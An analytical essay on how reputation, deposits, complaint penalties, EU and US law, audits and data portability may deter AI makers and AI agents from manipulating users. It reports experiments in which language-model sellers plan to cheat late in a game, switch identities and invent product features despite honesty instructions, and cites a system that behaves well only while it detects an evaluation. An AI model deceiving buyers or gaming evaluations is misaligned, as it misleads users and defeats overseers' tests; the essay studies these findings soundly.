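Public ratings should restrain sellers better than buyers' private memories, since they let one buyer warn the rest. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested public ratings in a market where GPT-4o played both sellers and buyers. A seller earned $4 on a high-quality product sold honestly and $6 on a low-quality one sold as high-quality. Buyers learned the true quality after the purchase and left a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

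The researchers also asked the sellers about their plans. All of them planned to cheat near the end of the game, and 63% planned to discard a bad record by returning under a new identity. Asking about a tactic may suggest it to the model, so the actual sales are better evidence. With ratings alone, 13% of the 357 sales (about 46) were counterfeit.

In a second version, sellers could back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit. A buyer who suspected a lie could pay $1 to have the product checked, and received the deposit if the claim was false. A seller caught lying lost $2 on the sale instead of gaining $6, so cheating on a product with a deposit earns less than honesty once buyers successfully challenge more than a quarter of false claims. Counterfeits fell to 14 of 462 sales, or 3%, and both buyers and sellers earned more.

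A deposit works even in the last round, because the penalty is an immediate loss of money rather than the loss of future customers. But the seller's claim has to be one that somebody can check, such as "this laptop has 32 gigabytes of memory." A claim like "this is the best laptop for you" would be much harder to judge.

### Penalties based on complaints

A marketplace often can't verify sellers' claims and can rely only on customers' complaints. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty for that situation. Their sellers are language models that write product listings and, when competing, invent features such as "fully waterproof". Four models told to be honest still invented 63% to 80% of the features they added.

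In the model, a trusted seller does more damage with the same lie because it reaches more buyers. Its buyers are also less suspicious, so a smaller share of those it misleads complain. Some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. If H is the harm a seller does, measured as a share between zero and one, the expected complaint rate is

D = (chance that a misled buyer complains) × H + (chance of a mistaken complaint) × (1 − H).

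The marketplace sees D but not H. Each round it lowers the seller's reputation r, which also runs from zero to one, by

penalty = c × (1 + λr) × (D − τ), or zero if D is below τ.

Here c sets the overall severity of the penalty. The allowance τ excludes the complaints that even an honest seller receives, and λ makes the penalty harsher for trusted sellers because their buyers complain less. The researchers set τ at about 7.5% and λ at about 3.6, so each complaint above the allowance is penalized about 4.6 times as heavily for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with none.

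Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake. An honest seller stays under the allowance and incurs no penalty. Suppose also that two sellers, one distrusted and one trusted, each do a harm of 0.5. If 92% of the distrusted seller's misled buyers complain, its complaint rate is 48.5%, or 41 points above the allowance. If only 20% of the trusted seller's misled buyers complain, its rate is 12.5%, or five points above. The distrusted seller's penalty would be about eight times the trusted seller's without the multiplier, but is less than twice as large with it. The rule therefore offsets much, but not all, of the protection that a good reputation gives a dishonest seller.

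Yang and colleagues compared this rule with five others, including a flat penalty, two standard reputation formulas and an alarm that reacts to accumulated complaints. Their rule gave the best combined result for consumers and honest sellers with all four models. Honest sellers kept all their sales under it, compared with 91% under the flat penalty and 96% under the reputation formulas. Without the allowance, they would have kept 89%.

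The penalty protected buyers mainly by steering them away from sellers that lied. It barely changed how much the AI sellers lied until the researchers added a short note to a seller's instructions whenever its rating fell. The note told the seller to watch its reputation and reconsider what might have lost it sales. With a version of the note that stayed in place for the rest of the game, the rate of invented features fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that lied most and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A generic note added at the same moments had no such effect, so these sellers did not connect lost sales with their lies unless prompted. A marketplace can impose the penalty by itself, but the note has to go into the seller's own software.

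The rule also works only if buyers find out they were misled. If misled buyers complain only slightly more often than satisfied ones, the marketplace can't tell dishonest sellers from honest ones, and the penalty fails. So the rule would do little against biased recommendations, which users rarely notice.

### Assistants that shop for people

An AI assistant that shops for its user could make reputation work better, because it can record every purchase and switch sellers without delay. Suppose half of a firm's customers have an assistant that always leaves after exposure, and a fifth of the other customers leave. In the base case, the share of customers who leave (s) then rises from 20% to 60%, and the threshold triples from $4.90 to $14.70.

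The AI customers in the credence-goods game had these abilities but did not use them. AI buyers are also easily misled by false listings. When Yang and colleagues showed four models an honest listing and one for the same product with invented features, the models chose the false one at least 80% of the time, and some almost always did. That choice is sensible if the buyer believes the listing. To resist false listings, an assistant would need the seller's record and instructions to give it some weight.

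Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated what happens when sellers respond to personal AI assistants. Six AI sellers rented cars to 200 AI renters. The sellers lost money on the advertised price and recovered it through a refuelling charge and an optional extra that was preselected in the contract. Half the renters received an assistant that could cancel the extra online.

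Without an assistant, the simulated renters usually read the contract but cancelled in time on only 36% of rentals, compared with 97% with an assistant. Renters with an assistant spent $13.70 a day less when sellers could not react. When sellers could react, they raised the daily rate by about $4.40 and cut their fees, and the saving fell to $8.70, about two thirds of the original. $3.70 of the remaining saving came from securing a car, because renters without an assistant sometimes failed to finish a booking and had to take taxis.

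Economic theory suggests that renters without an assistant should pay more overall, since they face the higher daily rate and still pay the fees. A forecast made without language models put their extra cost at $3.60 a day. In the 30 simulated markets, the extra cost averaged $0.40 a day, with a margin of error that included zero. These renters also benefited from the lower fees. In other versions of the market, however, they paid $5.60 a day more when sellers defended high fees against renters who did not read contracts, and $4.70 a day less when another company's model filled every role.

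These assistants restrained sellers by making tricks unprofitable; no seller had a public rating to lose. Removing the profit may be enough to deter sellers from using pre-ticked boxes, which software can untick. But sellers could resist the assistants by accepting cancellations only by phone, which cut the assistants' success rate to 13%.

An assistant can't undo a biased recommendation in this way, especially if the recommendation is its own. Someone who relies on an assistant to punish dishonest sellers has to trust that its maker doesn't take commissions from those sellers, which is no easier to check than the sellers' honesty.

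### How far the results carry over

The simulations are direct evidence about AI agents, which already do some buying and selling, but a poor guide to human customers. The simulated renters opened a contract on 82% of days, whereas field research cited by Huang and Xiao found that between 0.1% and 1% of shoppers open a software licence. In the credence-goods game, the AI customers tended to choose the same expert, the cheapest one. Experts who had any customers served about three of the four customers on average, compared with about 1.5 in the human experiment.

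Small changes in the set-up can also outweigh the effect under study. When Lei and colleagues let their sellers exchange messages and told them about money troubles, counterfeit sales under ratings alone fell from 46 to between 7 and 10, although one would expect money troubles to increase cheating. Each version ran only five times, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Huang and Xiao found that replacing only the sellers' model made most sellers abandon fees altogether. Predictions about a real market would therefore depend on which models its sellers use.

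A simulated seller has no investors, staff or brand, and the future affects its choices only as far as its instructions and model allow. An AI company deciding whether to slant its product's answers might weigh years of subscriptions against next quarter's revenue, and these experiments don't measure how it would choose.

Results from AI experiments deserve more confidence when people behave the same way. Lei and colleagues cite research finding that human sellers on eBay receive 44% more negative feedback shortly before they leave the site, so cheating near the end is not unique to language models. They also cite an experiment with AI sellers and human buyers in which deposits again reduced cheating compared with ratings alone.

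## What law, audits and data portability add

So far, the deterrence condition has included only lost business. A maker that manipulates its users may also be fined or sued, and public rules can make users more likely to find out and leave.

### Adding a penalty to the condition

Let q be the chance that a month of manipulation leads to a legal penalty, and F the size of that penalty per user. Manipulation then earns the maker g − qF a month on average instead of g, and the rest of the derivation is unchanged. Honesty pays if

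g ≤ p × s × m × δ/(1−δ) + q × F.

Suppose q is 1% and F is $100, so that the penalty adds $1 to the threshold.

| Case | Threshold from reputation alone | Threshold with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | $4.90 | $5.90 |
| Users almost never notice (p = 0.1%) | $0.10 | $1.10 |
| Users rarely leave (s = 2%) | $0.49 | $1.49 |
| The maker can build a new brand for $20 per user | $1.00 | $2.00 |
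| Everybody finds out and leaves | $490 | $491 |

The same penalty multiplies the threshold by eleven when users almost never notice, but makes almost no difference when they all find out and leave. It also helps when brands are replaceable, because the owner pays the fine whatever the app is called.

The second row assumes the authorities find out more than users do. If they act only after a public scandal, and punish one scandal in five, q falls to 0.02% and the penalty adds two cents. To deter hidden steering, the authorities need their own means of detection, such as the power to demand documents.

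Penalties also deter less when they come late. A firm with a monthly δ of 0.98 treats each dollar of a fine due in three years as 48 cents today, and one with a δ of 0.90 treats it as two cents. A firm also can't pay more than it has. Character.AI, which sold for about $1.60 per monthly user, could not have paid $100 per user.

### Bans and liability

Bans and rights to sue work by changing q and F. The EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. It also prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

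The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. In its guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission notes that a system can learn manipulative techniques through training on human feedback, much as the chatbot did in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. The ban does not apply if the manipulation is incidental and the maker has taken appropriate precautions, so makers have a reason to test their products. As an example of deception, the Commission describes a system that detects evaluations and behaves well only while they last.

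The requirement of significant harm excludes a lot of manipulation. The Commission wants the harm to be material for each person affected, and it wants the bans read narrowly because the fines are so high. A companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and drives some towards suicide could well meet the requirement. An assistant whose slanted advice costs each user $2 a month probably wouldn't, even with a billion users. Yet reputation may deter small, steady abuses like this least.

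The bans are more useful against severe harm to a few vulnerable people, which reputation may also fail to prevent. But loneliness is not on the list of protected vulnerabilities, so a lonely adult may have to rely on the general ban on manipulative techniques.

European consumer law fits biased recommendations better. It requires only that a practice be likely to change an average consumer's decision, and the Commission notes that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the choice. The law could therefore cover a chatbot that describes sponsored books at length and the others flatly.

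National authorities have been able to enforce the AI Act's bans since 2 August 2025, though Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes supervision as highly fragmented. The EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers a year later, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It can demand documents, examine models and, in serious cases, ask a maker to withdraw a model. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the first enforcement test in October. That test did not concern manipulation of users, so there is little evidence yet of how well the Act's ban on manipulation deters it.

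The maximum fine is small for a maker whose only business is a $20 monthly subscription, since 7% of a year's revenue is $16.80 per user. At a q of 1%, that adds 17 cents to the threshold. The fine is larger for a company such as Google, because it applies to the turnover of the whole group. Withdrawal from the market would be a much greater threat than the fine, since each honestly treated user is worth $490 in future profit.

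In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. In August 2026 it finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over false claims about an AI marketing service (FTC, 2026). That case concerned what the firms told their customers, not manipulation by a chatbot. The FTC has also proposed a policy statement on companies that "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with state laws, and warns that these companies risk deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. The same reasoning would seem to apply to a maker that secretly steers answers for a commission, although the FTC was objecting to state regulation.

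California's companion-chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), relies on private lawsuits. It requires operators to disclose certain information and to have a protocol on suicide and self-harm, and it gives minors extra protection. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to the Daily Journal.

Those damages could matter in the earlier example of a maker that manipulates 20,000 vulnerable users out of a million and comes out $110,000 a month ahead. If exposure led every victim to win $1,000, the maker would owe $20 million. With a 0.5% chance of exposure each month, the expected cost is $100,000 a month, so the maker would still come out $10,000 ahead. If each victim won damages for two violations, targeting them would be unprofitable. But few victims may sue, and the law helps only if the manipulation also breaches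 one of its specific duties.

### Outside audits

An audit can raise p, because an auditor can see the maker's private instructions to the model, its advertising contracts and its experiments on users. Suppose users almost never notice a form of steering, so the threshold is $0.10. If an annual audit has a 50% chance of finding the steering and the auditor publishes the result, p rises to about 4% a month on average and the threshold rises to about $4.20. If the auditor reports only to the company, the threshold stays at $0.10 unless someone leaks the report.

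The audits that American AI companies have promised mostly concern dangers other than manipulation. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed a White House accord on controls for their most advanced models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: the controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. The controls cover models' capabilities and alignment, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to other systems. The accord does not specifically mention manipulation of users, though an auditor could treat it as an alignment problem.

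The companies have since agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December and to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and there is no date for finishing the audits (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so it is too early to judge their effect. Florida's attorney general has gone further and asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

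A maker that knows when an auditor will test its product can stop manipulating users during the test. An auditor who examines the whole year's records is harder to fool.

### Disclosure and certification

Disclosure raises p by telling users what they would struggle to discover. Certification can raise s too, because it gives users reason to believe that a rival is better. In the earlier example, only 5% of users left an assistant that cost them $2 a month, because they expected its rival to cost them $1.50. If a trustworthy certificate persuaded them that the rival was honest, 20% would leave, and the threshold would rise from $1.23 to $4.90.

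*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested disclosure in a simulated market for AI systems. Over ten rounds, participants worked on tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and could delegate each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Without information about the systems, participants used AI too little when few systems were poor and too much when many were. When they saw each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data, they were better at avoiding the poor ones. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems, but it was smaller when most systems were poor.

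Participants who saw both measures avoided the bad systems, but they delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost about a fifth of what they could have earned. The labels were truthful and measured accuracy, and a label for honesty would be much harder to produce.

Evidence from other markets is fairly encouraging. Erlei and Cau's review of earlier research reports that prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and drew customers to the cleaner ones. Public report cards for health care also changed behaviour, but led some providers to select patients by risk. Firms with healthy food tend to disclose its nutritional content voluntarily while others don't, so compulsory labels give shoppers more information. However, most of this evidence comes from experience goods, whose quality buyers can judge after use. Chatbot advice is often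 a credence good, whose quality is hard to judge even then.

The disclosure rules now in force for chatbots are modest. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required makers to tell people that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Users of a shopping assistant already know that, and the disclosure doesn't tell them who pays for its recommendations. From July 2027, California will require companion-chatbot operators to publish how often they referred users to crisis services. These figures may help researchers compare apps, but an app could refer every suicidal user to a helpline and still pressure other users to stay.

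A more useful disclosure would state what the assistant's maker earns from each recommendation. Most customers in Erlei's experiment avoided selfish AI experts once they could see the experts' objectives, but they had good reason to trust that information. A legal penalty for false statements could give a company's own disclosure some of the same credibility.

### Taking one's data and memory elsewhere

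A right to move data raises s by making it easier to leave. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to obtain personal data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable form, and to have it sent directly to another company where technically feasible. This right fairly clearly covers a person's own messages to a chatbot. It is less clear whether it covers the conclusions an assistant has drawn about its user, which may be the most useful part of its memory.

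Suppose a right to portability halved every user's moving costs, which were earlier spread evenly from zero to $500. An assistant that costs its users $2 a month would lose 40% of them if exposed, instead of 20%, and the threshold would rise from $4.90 to $9.80. Easier switching might also force the maker to cut its profit margin, m. If m fell from $10 to $8, the threshold would be about $7.84, still well above the original $4.90.

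Portability achieves much less if users distrust the alternatives. If they expect a rival to cost them $1.50 a month, halving the moving costs raises the threshold only from $1.23 to $2.45. Certification and portability therefore work best together, because users can then identify a trustworthy alternative and move to it more easily.

No direct evidence yet shows that portability makes AI companies more honest. Anthropic's import tool shows that rivals will build such tools without a law, but the tools can import only what the old assistant lets its users export. A transfer also gives the new maker everything it needs to manipulate the user, including intimate confessions. The user at least chooses who receives the data, which was not the case in Character.AI's bankruptcy. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) reports fears that advertising firms and data brokers could exploit those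 chats. Portability does little for users who are attached to a particular companion or who have noticed nothing wrong.

### Whether law replaces reputation or feeds it

In Strahilevitz's view, good reputational information reduces the need for law, so the two are substitutes. Law could also weaken reputation, because people who think a regulator has checked an assistant may stop checking it themselves. If that lowered p from 5% to 3% in the base case, the threshold would fall by $1.96. At a q of 1%, the penalty would have to be $196 per user to offset that fall.

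Legal cases also produce information. After a family sued Character.AI over a death in 2024, several states began investigating the company. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), investigators found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, which 40 attorneys general then raised in a public filing.

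The information that a legal case reveals can deter manipulation more than the penalty does. In the base case, raising p by one percentage point deters as much as a 1% chance of a fine of $98 per user, which is $98 billion for a maker with a billion users. Court documents can also be more conclusive than users' complaints, so even a trusted maker has reason to fear them.

This works only if the documents become public and users can respond. A confidential settlement may compensate a victim without revealing to anyone else what happened. If users cannot leave, s is zero, the maker loses no business from publicity, and only the penalty deters manipulation. Law therefore seems more likely to strengthen the deterrent effect of reputation for general assistants, where users have alternatives, and to replace it for AI companions whose users are too attached to leave.

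### Objections to legal remedies

Critics can fairly object that authorities often punish the wrong things. Italy fined Replika €5 million under data protection law (Mills 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*), but a company could fix its privacy notices and age checks and still use guilt to keep adults talking. Mistaken fines also weaken deterrence. If an honest maker has a 0.5% monthly chance of a $100 fine and a manipulative one has a 1% chance, only the difference deters manipulation, and the fines also reduce the honest maker's profit. In the base case, the threshold then rises by about 25 cents, instead of the $1 it would rise if honest makers were never fined.

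The best approach is to punish conduct that investigators can prove, such as taking undisclosed payment for a recommendation, because honest makers then run little risk of punishment. Fines for related offences, such as privacy violations, can also help, since investigating them may turn up evidence of manipulation.

Compliance costs are a problem for small firms. SB 1119, a Californian bill on children's safety, would amend the companion-chatbot law. The Assembly passed it on 31 August 2026 and sent it to the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). The Assembly's analysis of the bill cites an industry group, American Innovators Network, which argues that it imposes disproportionate costs on startups. Suppose compliance costs $1.2 million a year. That is a hundredth of a cent per user per month for a maker with a billion users, but $1 for an app with 100,000, which could wipe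 out the profit that gives its maker a reason to be honest. The cost could also drive out the rivals that unhappy users would move to.

Exempting small firms altogether would be a mistake, because reputation deters manipulation least when an app is small and its brand is replaceable. Legislators could exempt these firms from expensive audits but still require them to disclose who owns the app and how it earns money, which costs very little.

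An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. Suppose it has six equally profitable clients and would lose one by criticising it. If exposure of a lenient report would cost it all six, leniency is more profitable unless the chance of exposure is above one in six. Exposure might cost it fewer than six, because some clients might prefer a lenient auditor, as the issuers of mortgage securities preferred generous rating agencies. Having auditors report to an independent board committee, as the White House accord provides, helps a little. It would help more if companies paid into a common fund, an outside body assigned the auditors, and a second auditor rechecked some of the results.

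Manipulation is also hard to ban because it is hard to define. The Future of Privacy Forum finds that the EU's test sets a high threshold and includes some highly subjective elements. The Commission's guidelines are non-binding, so the final interpretation belongs to the EU's Court of Justice. A maker may not know in advance whether a warm goodbye is friendly or manipulative.

Courts apply other vague standards, such as reasonable care, and make them clearer case by case. Regulators can also act without a general definition of manipulation. They can prohibit particular practices, such as a companion app ignoring a clear goodbye, or run paired tests to see whether an assistant's advice changes when a sponsor pays. Makers will look for tactics that the prohibitions omit, and a polite curiosity hook could easily be one of them. A general ban remains useful for those cases, even if authorities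 can enforce it only against the worst.
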